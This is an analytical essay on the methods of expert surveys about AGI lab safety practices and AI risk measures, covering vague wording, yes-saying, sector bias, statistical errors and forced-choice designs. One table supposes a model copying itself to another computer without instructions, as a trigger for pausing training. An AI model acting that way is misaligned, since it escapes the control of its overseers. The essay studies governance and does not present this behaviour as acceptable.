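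They then asked respondents whether each measure would effectively reduce systemic risks. The criteria had already screened the measures for something very close to this, so it would have been surprising if experts had thought most of them useless. It was sensible to leave out measures that nobody believed in, since each respondent had to make 108 ratings (27 measures against four kinds of risk) and the survey was meant to find the best measures for regulators to require. But the paper's central finding, that experts consider a wide range of measures effective, is partly a result of the criteria.

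The list also went through a trial with experts. Before a workshop at a Center for Human-Compatible AI conference in June 2024, 15 attendees rated an earlier version with 37 measures for how effective they would be over the next five years. Uuk and colleagues used the ratings and the discussion to refine the list to 27, but they do not give reasons for individual cuts. Comparing the two versions shows what changed:

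- 22 measures stayed as separate entries, some with small changes.
- Nine measures became three. For example, safety incident reports and the sharing of security information became one entry.
- Six measures disappeared: preventing jumps in capabilities, publishing risk assessments, third-party audits of training data, restricting users with a history of misuse, restricting deepfakes, and identifying AI-generated content.
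- Two measures were new: outside assessment of how a company tests its models, and sharing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) with a regulator.

The attendees' five highest-rated measures all stayed on the list as separate entries, but none of their five lowest-rated measures did. Three of the lowest-rated measures disappeared: identifying AI-generated content, restricting deepfakes and restricting users. The other two, ethics reviews and requiring two people to approve critical decisions, became part of a larger entry. This looks a lot like the cut-off in the model, with an early group of experts removing what a later group might have rejected. The cut-off cannot be the whole explanation, because the other three measures that disappeared were not among the five lowest.

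Merging measures can also hide disagreement. The new entry, "risk-focused governance structures", combined ethics boards and two-person approval with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams. One workshop participant had written of ethics reviews that "recent events at OpenAI indicate how ineffective these can be". In the main survey, between 59% and 79% of respondents, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that the combined measure would be effective, and it became one of the paper's eight priority measures. A respondent who valued internal audits but thought ethics boards useless had to give one rating to the whole package, so a regulator cannot tell from the result which parts the experts thought effective.

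The 2024 list also draws heavily on the 2023 survey, which Uuk and colleagues cite as a source for 15 of their 27 measures and as the only source for three: devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety, disclosing how a company makes high-stakes decisions, and registering large training runs. None of the five practices with the lowest means in 2023 is on the final list, and only one of them, avoiding jumps in capabilities, was on the longer version with 37 measures. Whistleblower protections are on the final list, and Uuk and colleagues cite for them a page where Schuett and colleagues list practices that respondents had suggested.

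Some people also took part in both projects. Noemi Dreksler is an author of both papers, Lennart Heim co-wrote the 2023 survey and answered the 2024 one, and at least three people answered both. Most of the publicly named 2024 respondents were not among those named in 2023, though, and they answered a different question, so their support for third-party audits is useful additional evidence about audits. But the two lists share too many sources to count as two independent samples of what someone could propose.

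### Words that make disagreement difficult

People who write a survey choose how to word each proposal as well as which proposals to include. One of the 2023 statements with 98% agreement was that "AGI labs should establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment". To disagree, an expert would have to want inappropriate restrictions or none at all. An expert could agree whether she wanted to ban a few dangerous uses or withhold the model from the public.

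The same thing happens with the statement that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. If ten experts would each pause at a different level on a danger scale from 1 to 10, all ten would agree with the statement. If "sufficiently dangerous" were replaced with "level 4", only the four experts whose limits are 4 or lower would agree. Support would fall from 100% to 40% without any change in opinion.

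The table adds a threshold, a date or a named actor to four of the 2023 statements. For each new version, it gives an objection that an expert who agreed with the original could reasonably raise. The new versions are illustrations, and no survey has tested them.

| 2023 statement, shortened | Agreement | A more specific version | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models after deployment | 98% | From January 2024, labs should block internet access for their most capable model until an outside auditor approves it. | Many harmless uses need internet access. |
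| Labs should take "adequate measures" against espionage | 97% | By the end of 2024, everyone with access to a lab's most capable model files should hold a government security clearance. | Many good researchers are foreign citizens who could not get one. |
| Labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" | 92% | Labs should stop training any model that copies itself to another computer without instructions, and resume only with a government agency's consent. | The agency may lack the expertise to decide. |
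| A "significant fraction" of staff should work on safety rather than capabilities | 96% | By the end of 2024, at least 30% of a lab's technical staff should work on safety. | Labs would relabel existing jobs to meet the target. |

Some respondents would have accepted all four of the specific versions. The original statements cannot reveal how many.

However, qualifiers like these explain little of the overall agreement. The substance of five statements depends on "appropriate", "adequate" or "sufficiently": the ones on safety restrictions, espionage, pausing, containing dangerous models, and open-sourcing. Average agreement was 90.5% for these five and 84.6% for the other 45, so leaving out the five would lower the survey's overall average of 85.2% by only 0.6 percentage points.

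A vague word doesn't guarantee agreement. Seven of 51 respondents disagreed with the statement that labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that it is "sufficiently safe" to do so. That was one of the highest shares of disagreement in the survey. The statement doesn't specify how safe the release must be, but it puts the burden of proof on the lab, and an expert who supports open-source AI can object to that. Agreement ranged from 42% to 98% across the 15 statements that use the word "powerful", which the questionnaire never defined.

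Schuett and colleagues deliberately chose abstract wording, and they think it raised agreement overall. But they suspect that some statements about deployment lost support because they were too general, since the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. They also speculate that registering training runs with "an appropriate state actor" got less support because respondents weren't sure which one that would be. These explanations are compatible, because a word like "appropriate" raises agreement if readers take it to mean whatever they prefer, but can lower it if they imagine a bad choice. A general statement also loses support if it leaves out an exception that readers care about.

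Some pairs of statements in the survey suggest that naming an actor can greatly change how many respondents agree. 94% of respondents agreed that labs should increase outside scrutiny as their models become more capable, but only 59% agreed that labs should let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment. The second statement is more specific, but it also differs in substance, because letting a competitor examine an unreleased product raises its own problems. A split-ballot experiment with vague and specific versions of the same proposal would separate the effect of precision from the effect of substance.

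Uuk and colleagues made objections harder with another kind of wording, telling respondents to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that a capable regulator would supervise them. An expert who expected companies to turn audits into a formality had to set that doubt aside. Several respondents remarked that much depended on these assumptions, and the authors acknowledge that they may have overestimated the measures' practical effect. Agreement was nevertheless lower than in 2023. Even for the top measure, incident reporting and information sharing, it ranged from 70% to 91% across the four kinds of risk.

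### Did company staff approve of their own practices?

If the 2023 list drew heavily on what labs were doing, lab staff might have been rating their own work. They did report the highest average agreement of the three sectors. The Unjournal evaluator who asked for selection criteria saw a possible bias in labs agreeing with statements selected from labs' practices (quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, 2025). Schuett and colleagues instead took the higher agreement as a sign that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more, and the Centre for the Governance of AI repeated this interpretation in its public summary.

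If the evaluator is right, lab staff should be most enthusiastic, relative to everyone else, about practices that labs already had. The published means for individual statements do not show this. On the four established practices and the planned third-party audits, lab staff averaged 1.83 and respondents from academia and civil society averaged 1.82. Averages this close to the maximum of 2 leave little room for a gap, but people outside the labs liked these practices just as much.

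The lab staff's biggest lead was on letting other labs' researchers scrutinise models, which they rated 1.22 and the others 0.25. They were also keener on board risk committees (1.61 against 1.08), which no lab seemed to have. They were less keen on pausing development of dangerous models (1.36 against 1.91) and on registering large training runs with a government (0.87 against 1.32). They may have trusted other labs more, and governments less, than outsiders did. But the groups were small, and Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any statement.

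The finding that lab staff agreed more overall is doubtful, because the Mann-Whitney test behind it compared individual ratings, not people. Schuett and colleagues write in their methods section that they tested "the overall population of responses across all items".

That can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If any two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, for example, 45 ratings from one respondent would give about as much information about her group's average as five independent ratings. A better test would first average each person's ratings and then compare the 25 averages in one group with the 13 in the other. The authors had also planned regression analyses of the effect of sector, but dropped them because the sample was too small.

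The Mann-Whitney statistic for labs against civil society is also impossibly large. It is reported as 1,106,715, but it cannot exceed the number of pairs of ratings that the test compares. Even if all 25 lab staff and all 13 people from civil society had rated all 50 statements, there would be only 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs. Either the statistic or the description of the groups must be wrong.

The published means for individual statements do not match the reported sector means either. The table compares the two.

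| | AGI labs | Civil society | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector mean reported in the paper | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| Average of the 50 published statement means | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.45 |

By the second calculation, academics agreed slightly more than lab staff. The two calculations should differ somewhat, because respondents could skip statements and belong to more than one sector, and the calculations may have grouped them differently. For instance, the tables by statement include 11 academics and 11 people from civil society, rather than 13 of each. But the lab group has 25 people in both calculations, and weighting each statement by the number of lab staff who rated it raises their average only from 1.42 to 1.44.

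The sector gap is therefore poor evidence either that company staff were judging their own work or that the people who know the technology best are the most supportive. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by repeating the analysis, because Schuett and colleagues withheld respondents' sectors from the public data to protect anonymity.

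## Lists that contain nothing to reject

No two of the 50 practices on the 2023 list conflict, so a lab could adopt them all at once. Each practice had more supporters than opponents. The survey would have needed a different list to distinguish experts who sincerely wanted all 50 from any who agreed out of habit.

A *rejected option* is a listed proposal that researchers can expect a substantial share of respondents to turn down. It can take several forms:

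- Disputed proposals are ones that specialists have argued against, such as legal duties that begin at a fixed amount of training compute.
- Rival proposals answer the same question in incompatible ways. Nobody can consistently want governments alone to set a limit and companies alone to set it.
- Deliberately weak items are ones that no attentive respondent should accept. Researchers include them only to check how people are answering.

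Pollsters use questions that almost no one can truthfully answer yes to, to catch people who click through a survey for the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tried four such questions on 11,114 American adults. Respondents had to say whether they used a social media platform that does not exist, had received money from a railway agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare class of icebreaker. About 18% said yes to at least one. Once Mercer removed those people, the share who answered yes to 10 or more of 15 other questions fell from 7% to 1%.

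Items that appeal to opposite camps can also reveal respondents who approve of everything. Pew Research Center's *Respondents who approve of everything* (2020) looked for people who approved of Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Theresa May, Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron and Barack Obama's health care law. About 2% of respondents approved of all six, but the share rounded to zero in the polls that recruited people by postal address. Experts who answer a personal invitation are probably more like the people recruited by address, so few of them are likely to approve of everything. Both checks would miss a weaker tendency to agree that affects only some answers.

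### What a run of approvals can show

Imagine that a careful respondent approves of a popular practice 95% of the time and of an unpopular one 20% of the time, while a yes-sayer approves of whatever she reads. Suppose also that one respondent in ten is a yes-sayer, and that somebody has just approved of all ten practices on a short list. If all ten are popular, a careful respondent would do this with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a yes-sayer would do it with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this person is a yes-sayer is

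0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.60) = 0.16

Her answers raised the estimate only from 10% to 16%. The table shows what happens if the researchers replace some of the popular practices with unpopular ones.

| Unpopular practices among the ten | Chance that a careful respondent approves of all ten | Chance that someone who approves of all ten is a yes-sayer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 16% |
| 1 | 13% | 47% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 81% |
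| 3 | 0.6% | 95% |

In this model, a respondent who disagrees with even one practice cannot be a yes-sayer. Including unpopular practices gives careful respondents more chances to disagree. Respondents in 2023 disagreed about twice each on average, but that average doesn't show how many never disagreed.

The 98% support for third-party audits is still evidence that experts favor them, even if some respondents say yes to everything. Suppose only 20% of careful respondents approved of audits. Yes-sayers would then have to make up 97.5% of the sample for the total to reach 98%. But only 42% of respondents endorsed notifying other labs, so yes-sayers can be at most 42% of the sample, and with that many, audits would get only about 54%. Yes-saying is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores for single practices. The list still can't support the broader claim that experts endorse safety practices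 in general, because it hardly tested whether there are any they would reject.

Adding respondents does not help if the same flaw affects all of them. *Too good to be true* (2016) shows by calculation that even if only one police line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect, ten witnesses who all pick him are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so ten of them would rarely agree unless something had steered them. A survey statement that each expert can interpret differently, such as the one on "appropriate" restrictions, is a comparable flaw, and 500 experts would probably read it as generously as 51 did. But unanimity is suspicious only where honest people would have differed, and we would expect careful experts to agree almost unanimously that a company should assess the risks of a powerful model before releasing it.

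### Rival answers in the thresholds survey

The 2024 survey on thresholds comes closest to the missing test. It had the same lead author, Schuett, and the same scale as the 2023 survey, but it often listed several competing answers to a question, and respondents rated each one separately.

| Question | Answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
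| | Governments alone | -0.42 |
| | AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| | AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| How many risk thresholds should there be? | More than two tiers | 0.50 |
| | Two tiers | 0.02 |
| | A single threshold for unacceptable risk | -0.67 |
| How many training compute thresholds should there be? | At least two tiers | 0.24 |
| | A single threshold | -0.53 |

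Experts evidently do disagree when a survey includes an option they object to. The most unpopular answer, "AI companies alone", was also a realistic option. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that developers such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published safety frameworks with their own thresholds, so this answer was close to how the industry already worked.

The rating of -1.43 also limits how many yes-sayers there can have been. Everyone who agrees with a statement contributes at least 1 to the sum, and everyone else contributes at least -2. If a share *a* of respondents agree, the mean is therefore at least

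*a* − 2(1 − *a*) = 3*a* − 2

and a mean of -1.43 is possible only if *a* is 0.19 or less. At most 19% of those who rated the statement can have been agreeing with everything, and the true figure is probably much smaller. The same survey's most popular statement, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, had a mean of 1.56. Even if 19% of respondents had given it the top score out of habit, the others must have averaged about 1.46. Most of the agreement in this survey was therefore something other than yes-saying.

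On average, respondents rejected self-regulation by companies and, less firmly, governments as well. Wanting to look responsible might lead someone to reject self-regulation, but it would not lead her to reject governments too, so respondents were not just choosing whatever sounded strictest.

All five clearly negative statements were worded in a way that made them easy to reject. Three contain the word "solely" and two contain "a single", so anyone who could think of one exception had a reason to disagree. The word "appropriate" has the opposite effect, making statements easy to accept. Some of the opposition may have been to excluding everyone else, because respondents readily agreed that thresholds should be set with input from AI companies (1.12).

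Agreement can fall sharply when respondents see alternatives, as the ratings on risk thresholds show. Respondents agreed that there should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). They also agreed that companies should keep risks between the two as low as reasonably practicable (0.90). Together, these statements describe a two-tier system. Yet when the questionnaire listed two tiers alongside "a single" and "more than two", the two-tier option averaged only 0.02. Respondents may have accepted each component as sensible but become unsure when they had to compare whole systems. This probably explains part of the drop better than a wish for further thresholds, which would also be consistent with the earlier answers, because "more than two tiers" averaged only 0.50 and about a quarter of respondents were neutral on each of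 the two options. The 2023 respondents rated only components.

Rejected options account for little of the difference in average agreement between the two surveys. The paper on thresholds gives means in its text for 90 of the 98 statements, and these average 0.86, compared with 1.39 for the practices in the 2023 survey. Without the five statements that had clearly negative means, the average rises only to 0.95.

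### Differences between the surveys

Too much else changed between the two surveys to attribute the new disagreement to the new kind of list alone. The 2023 respondents specialised in AGI safety and governance, while the 2024 group included many members of the OECD's expert network, who came from governments, businesses, universities and civil society in many countries. Of the respondents who agreed to be named, only Holden Karnofsky appears in both surveys. The second group answered about 17 months later, after companies had published safety frameworks and the EU had passed its AI Act. The subject also changed to thresholds, which are partly technical, so experts who want the same level of caution can disagree about how to design them.

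The thresholds survey also left out the important question of whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues concede that it "may have implicitly suggested that thresholds are desirable". A sceptic could have disagreed with each of the six statements on how to define thresholds, but the survey included no statement that AI governance should do without them. Some participants raised this doubt in their written comments. Four thought the fixed answers were too restrictive for people who disagreed with the survey's assumptions.

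People outside the field also rejected some proposals when surveyed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports local officials' views on a range of policies in 2022 and 2023. Large majorities backed stricter data privacy rules (80%) and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation (76%), but 58% disagreed with a universal basic income, and more officials opposed than supported a ban on facial recognition by law enforcement. These officials were not AI specialists and were judging public policy, so their answers don't show what the 2023 experts would have rejected. They do suggest that including very popular proposals in a list doesn't necessarily lead respondents to approve the contested ones too.

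### The least popular practices of 2023

Three practices on the 2023 list came closest to being rejected: notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, avoiding jumps in capabilities, and letting researchers from other labs scrutinise a model before release. Support for them was lukewarm, but few respondents opposed them outright.

| Practice | Mean | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or "don't know" |
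|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other labs | 0.44 | 16 | 5 | 17 |
| Avoid capabilities jumps | 0.64 | 21 | 6 | 10 |
| Scrutiny by other labs | 0.72 | 23 | 6 | 10 |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one on each of the three practices. Their mean ratings were above zero, unlike those of the least popular statements in the thresholds survey. A few opponents and neutral answers lowered the means, and most supporters agreed only somewhat (12 of 16, 13 of 21 and 16 of 23). All three statements were optional, so some experts who disliked the practices may have skipped them. The lowest mean from any of the three sectors was 0.0, or neutral, which the small group of civil society respondents gave to notifying other labs.

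Two of the three practices would have competitors share information or access. Participants at a workshop that ran alongside the survey named antitrust law as a possible obstacle to cooperation between labs. Schuett and colleagues think respondents may have had substantive objections to notifying other labs, or may have doubted that it was feasible. They add that, if feasibility was the concern, the practice may be more feasible than respondents expected, since OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which they think was unlikely to be a coincidence. The survey did not ask for reasons, so the score for notifying other labs, the lowest on the list, could reflect either objections to the practice or doubts that it would work.

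The statement on capabilities jumps is a better example of an option that experts might reject. If every lab refused to deploy a model "much more capable than any existing models", the technology available to the public could advance only in small steps. An expert may want that, or may think a large advance is fine if the lab has tested the model well. The statement named a restriction that would affect some labs, and it drew the highest rate of disagreement in the survey. Few of the other statements named such a restriction.

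### What respondents added

At the end of the 2023 questionnaire, respondents could name important practices that were missing, and they suggested 50. Only two of these came up twice, an internal review board and a merge-and-assist clause. Such a clause is usually a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely and to help it instead. A few suggestions overlap with the original list or with one another. For example, two entries would have labs produce realistic models of catastrophic risk.

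Many of the additions are no more controversial than the original 50. They include protecting whistleblowers, disclosing where training data comes from, and keeping logs of interactions with a system. Others would probably have divided the field:

- considering caps on the size of models
- having to build systems from several models of limited size instead of one ever larger model
- obeying mandatory standards for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model
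- reporting computing clusters and training plans to rival labs
- limiting harm to AI systems that might be sentient

Some of the suggestions are also in tension with each other. One respondent wanted labs to restrict access to approved and vetted applications, and another wanted licences that permit degrees of openness. The invited experts could therefore supply disputed and rival proposals themselves, and the researchers could have sent these to everyone to rate in a second questionnaire. Nearly all the suggestions came from one respondent each, and nobody knows how many of the other 50 would have agreed.

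Schuett and colleagues take the additions as a sign that the original 50 practices are not enough for good governance of AGI labs. That may be right, but the survey asked only for additions. Suppose that half of the respondents thought labs should follow 80 practices and the other half thought 20 would do. The first half would have suggested more practices, the second half would have left the question blank, and the published result would look the same. Respondents could give a low rating to a practice they considered pointless, but if they thought each practice reasonable by itself and the whole list too long, they had no way to say so. The survey could also have asked which practices to drop.

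### Disputed proposals that a list could carry

Surveys could have included several proposals from recent policy debates that some experts reject. The best documented is the use of training compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify the general-purpose models that it treats as a systemic risk, and a US executive order, since rescinded, imposed requirements on companies that used more than 10²⁶. Critics object that such thresholds are easy to game and go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Schuett and colleagues cite criticisms, including a 2024 paper by Sara Hooker, that the existing thresholds lack an evidence-based justification. In their own survey, the statement that some thresholds should be based on compute had a mean of only 0.28 and a wider spread of answers than any other statement. Participants in the accompanying public consultation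 were similarly split. Of those who commented, 26 wanted compute thresholds only alongside other kinds, 3 thought they were enough on their own and 4 strongly opposed them.

Experts also disagree about whether models with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download and run) need separate thresholds. Respondents from the private sector leaned against the idea, with a mean of -0.42, and the others leaned in favour, with 0.52. The two groups were similarly far apart on whether compute thresholds should trigger further scrutiny (-0.17 and 0.79). The published means are consistent with groups as small as 12 and 33 people, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Still, the 2023 survey did not find this pattern on any single practice, and a regulator would want to know about it before drafting a rule.

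Specialists disagree even about what security research to do. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked for ratings of research areas in AI reliability and security, and three topics in hardware and infrastructure security were among the ten with the most varied ratings. The paper suggests that experts may disagree fundamentally about how to make progress on these topics. On the 2023 list, 88% agreed with a general statement that labs' security should eventually match that of intelligence agencies. A statement committing labs to one way of securing their hardware might have exposed this disagreement.

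Respondents might also have rejected a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold. The thresholds survey included the statement that, because methods of estimating risk are unreliable, exceeding a threshold should not automatically bar a system from release. Respondents did not agree on this statement (mean 0.00), but they agreed strongly that a company should examine such a system further before deploying it (mean 1.49).

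The two surveys overlap most closely on pausing development. The 2023 survey's statement on pausing had a mean of 1.61, and 92% of respondents endorsed it. In the thresholds survey, support depended heavily on what would trigger the pause. The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses had a mean of 0.50 and the second-widest spread of all 98 statements. The mean was 0.83 for pausing when a company exceeds such a threshold and cannot put adequate safeguards in place, and 1.27 for pausing when a model crosses a red line, which the questionnaire defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

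## Agreement without costs or priorities

Support for a pause depended on what would trigger it, and it probably also depends on what a lab would have to give up. A lab that stops training for a month falls a month behind its rivals while still paying its staff. An expert might accept that but object to a year's pause, and she can't record the difference on a five-point scale. The argument's third premise, that people who agree with a practice want it despite what must be given up for it, holds only if respondents had a realistic idea of what that would be.

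### Four things that "agree" can mean

An expert who agrees that labs should commission outside audits could mean any of these:

- Audits are good in principle.
- Audits would work, in the sense of reducing the risk.
- Audits should come before most other practices.
- Audits are worth a stated cost, such as a two-month delay to every release.

A respondent can hold some of these views without the others. She may think outsiders should be able to check powerful companies but doubt that auditors know how to find dangerous capabilities. Or she may think audits work but still want labs to protect whistleblowers first.

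The 2023 survey mostly measured approval in principle. Some respondents may have read "should" as taking everything into account, including cost, but the statements gave no costs or dates, so each respondent had to assume her own. Under two of the statements, labs should publish the results of internal risk assessments and of outside scrutiny "unless this would unduly reveal proprietary information" or create significant risks, so someone worried about trade secrets had no reason to object. Agreement with these statements was 86.5% and 89.5%.

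Other statements clearly implied a sacrifice and still got broad agreement. Of 51 respondents, 49 agreed that labs should have a significant fraction of employees work on safety rather than capabilities, which means fewer people working on the next product, and nobody disagreed. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing from the list, several respondents brought up costs themselves, mentioning the need to balance profits against benefits to society. One suggestion was that labs should protect themselves against being sued for giving up profits.

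In the 2024 survey, experts rated whether each measure would work if conditions were ideal. They were told to assume, among other things, that every company had a legal duty to adopt it and that oversight was competent. If every company must commission audits, none is at a disadvantage to a rival that skips them, so the assumption removed one of the main costs of acting responsibly. Uuk and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as direct endorsements of implementation, and say they did not fully consider costs. Respondents could mark a measure as "not feasible", but only if they thought the science or technology was too immature. At least 91% considered each measure feasible in this sense, but they may not have thought it affordable.

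Two statements in the thresholds survey did mention costs. Respondents agreed that companies should reduce intermediate risks unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit (a mean of 0.90), and agreed less strongly that cost-benefit analysis should help set risk thresholds (0.59). They evidently thought costs should count, but the survey had no question about how much cost they would accept.

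The same survey contains some evidence that experts do not just endorse whatever is cheap. Notifying the government costs a company very little and pausing development costs a lot, but respondents supported the two almost equally (means of 1.26 and 1.27) if a model crosses a red line, where the questionnaire defined the danger as unacceptable. For the less extreme capability thresholds, they preferred notifying the government (1.04) to pausing when adequate safeguards are unavailable (0.83).

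### Choosing ten measures out of 27

Besides asking for ratings, Uuk and colleagues asked their 76 experts which combination of ten measures would reduce systemic risks most effectively. This was the only question in the three surveys on which respondents could not endorse everything. The most common choice was third-party audits before deployment (64%), followed by incident reporting and the sharing of security information (55%), whistleblower protections (54%) and risk assessments before deployment (53%). More than 40% of respondents chose each of the eight measures that the paper names as priorities.

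That 40% is only slightly above what random choice would produce. Someone who picks ten of the 27 measures at random has a 10/27, or 37%, chance of including any particular one. If everyone picks ten, the average across all measures must also be 37%, whatever they think of the list. The published percentages add up to 999%, which is ten choices per person after rounding.

We can also work out how far the results would vary if the choices were random. The standard deviation of a measure's share would be

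√(0.37 × 0.63 / 76) = 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points, so about 95% of measures would land between 26% and 48%. About eight of the 27 would exceed 40% by luck alone. In the actual survey 13 did.

Five measures scored above this range: the four already named and risk-focused governance structures (49%). Another five scored below it:

- restrictions on fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model (24%)
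- registering large training runs in advance (18%)
- training models to be harmless (17%)
- safety drills (16%)
- unlearning techniques, which try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model (9%)

The remaining 17 measures are hard to distinguish from an average one, though the experts didn't choose at random. These measures include three of the paper's eight priorities: intolerable risk thresholds (45%), outside assessment of how companies test their models (45%), and input and output filtering (42%).

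Uuk and colleagues also considered the ratings, and all eight priority measures had over 50% agreement for every kind of risk. But so did two measures that are not among the eight, deploying models in stages and investing in safety relative to capabilities, and 41% of respondents chose each of them. A regulator should be more confident in the top four or five measures than in exactly which eight made the list.

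### Measures that moved

The measures fall in a similar but not identical order by ratings and by choices. The table compares the two for ten measures, with agreement averaged over the four kinds of risk. The ranks are out of 27.

| Measure | Average agreement | Rank | Chosen among the ten | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 81% | 1 | 55% | 2 |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 79% | 2 | 53% | 4 |
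| Third-party audits before deployment | 77% | 3 | 64% | 1 |
| Advanced model access for vetted outside researchers | 76% | 4 | 39% | 14 |
| Vetted researcher access | 72% | 6 | 36% | 15 |
| Whistleblower protections | 71% | 7 | 54% | 3 |
| Transparent governance structures | 64% | 11= | 32% | 19= |
| Sharing safety cases | 62% | 13 | 30% | 21 |
| Advanced information security | 53% | 21 | 41% | 10= |
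| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 51% | 24 | 46% | 6 |

The two rankings of all 27 measures have a correlation of about 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order, so the ratings contain information about priorities. But they would have misled anyone who used them to decide between banning high-stakes applications and giving researchers advanced access to models. The ban rose 18 places when respondents had to choose, and researcher access fell 10.

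Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts may consider prohibitions more effective in combination with other measures. They also caution that some of the movement may come from inconsistent answers to a complex survey. Another possible reason is that specialised measures get lower average ratings. For information security, agreement was 66% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but only 36% for harmful bias. Someone putting together a package can include information security for the former and use another measure to address bias.

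Overlap probably explains some of the falls. Audits and both kinds of researcher access let outsiders examine a model, so an expert who has already chosen audits gains less by adding the other two. She may leave a measure out of her ten and still value it.

Experts from different fields also disagreed in this task. The published breakdown implies that only 2 of the 29 AI safety specialists chose risk assessments before development, compared with 24 of the other 47 experts. In the 2023 survey, whose respondents specialised in AGI safety and governance, 94% agreed that labs should assess risks before training powerful models. The two surveys had different respondents and wording, and the 2024 specialists may have considered assessments before deployment sufficient. Some respondents also doubted that anyone could forecast specific risks before training. Still, it seems that almost everyone in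 a field can approve of a practice while very few make it a priority.

The top-ten task did not test whether safeguards were worth their cost, because each choice took one of ten places, however expensive it was. Protecting whistleblowers took one place, and so did a limit set by a third party that would halt development immediately, although the halt could cost a company far more. Many respondents explained that they had favoured practical measures that outsiders could check, so some were considering more than effectiveness.

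### A feature or a bug?

Schuett and colleagues defended the high agreement on their abstract statements as "a feature, not a bug", because researchers can first find the practices with broad support and work out the details later.

There is a good case for asking about the principle before the details. If the survey had proposed a 30-day audit, some experts might have disagreed because 30 days is too short and others because it is too long. The result would have looked like opposition to audits, although all of them wanted audits of some length. Since 50 of 51 experts accept the principle, the people drafting the rules can concentrate on the design.

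The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) objects that abstract agreement is hard to interpret as a sign of what should happen in practice. The evaluator argues that most of the survey's statements did not make respondents weigh the trade-offs of real governance, and asks whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases.

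The evaluator is right that the 2023 data are insufficient to answer this question. Schuett and colleagues are right that agreement on a principle is useful before anyone has settled the details, but they also recommend the findings to regulators who are choosing specific provisions, such as a duty to audit. Whoever writes that duty has to specify how much access auditors get and how long a company must wait for them. A legislator can cite the survey as evidence that experts accept audits, but not that they accept a three-month wait.

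Support for audits would probably survive a moderate delay. In 2023, 43 of 51 respondents strongly agreed with them, and in 2024 they were the most popular choice when respondents could pick only a limited number of practices. Strong agreement doesn't prove that respondents would accept a delay, but they are presumably less likely to give up a practice when it becomes inconvenient than people who only somewhat agree with it.

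The 2023 ratings do not seem to follow the practices' likely costs. Notifying a government before deployment is cheap compared with an outside audit, but its mean rating was 0.90, against 1.80 for audits, and 24 of its 37 supporters only somewhat agreed. Respondents may have judged audits worth the expense or ignored the expense altogether, and the ratings would look much the same in either case.

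### Questions that make people choose

In a *forced choice*, respondents must choose between options or rank them, so they cannot endorse everything. The top-ten task is a simple version. Several other designs would give more information about priorities, and some can include costs.

In a *ranking*, respondents put the practices in order. This separates practices that a rating scale leaves bunched near the top, such as the seven with 98% agreement in 2023. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the practices are, and few people could put 50 of them in a meaningful order.

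*Best-worst scaling* makes the job easier by dividing the list into small sets. A respondent might see five practices at a time and pick the most and the least important. Her two answers settle seven of the ten possible comparisons between pairs, because the best practice beats the other four and the worst one loses to the three in the middle as well. Researchers then calculate a score for each practice:

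(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

The score runs from -1 to 1. Showing each of 50 practices three times, in sets of five, would take 30 sets. At 22 seconds a set, respondents would need 11 minutes, which is the median time they spent on the whole 2023 questionnaire. Respondents cannot raise the scores by agreeing with everything, because they must choose a worst practice each time they choose a best one.

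In *budget allocation*, respondents divide a limited resource among practices. Researchers could tell them that a lab can delay each release by up to 12 weeks, and that an audit takes six weeks, a staged release four, red teaming three and a risk assessment two. All four practices would take 15 weeks, so respondents would have to drop or shorten something. These durations are invented, and the answers in a real survey would only be as good as the researchers' estimates of how long each practice takes. Experts may also reject the premise, for instance because a lab can do some of the work in parallel.

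In a *conjoint* design, respondents choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. One package might combine outside audits with an eight-week delay and rules that bind every company, and another might combine internal testing with no delay and voluntary rules. From many of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature changes the chance that respondents pick a package. If outside audits raised that chance by 20 percentage points and each extra month of delay lowered it by 5 points, the average respondent would accept about four months of delay in exchange for outside audits, assuming every month had the same effect.

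A conjoint study would directly address the evaluator's question about delays, but it would be difficult in a small field. If 51 respondents each compared ten pairs of packages, the estimate for a feature with two versions would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The true margin would probably be wider, because each person's choices tend to be similar.

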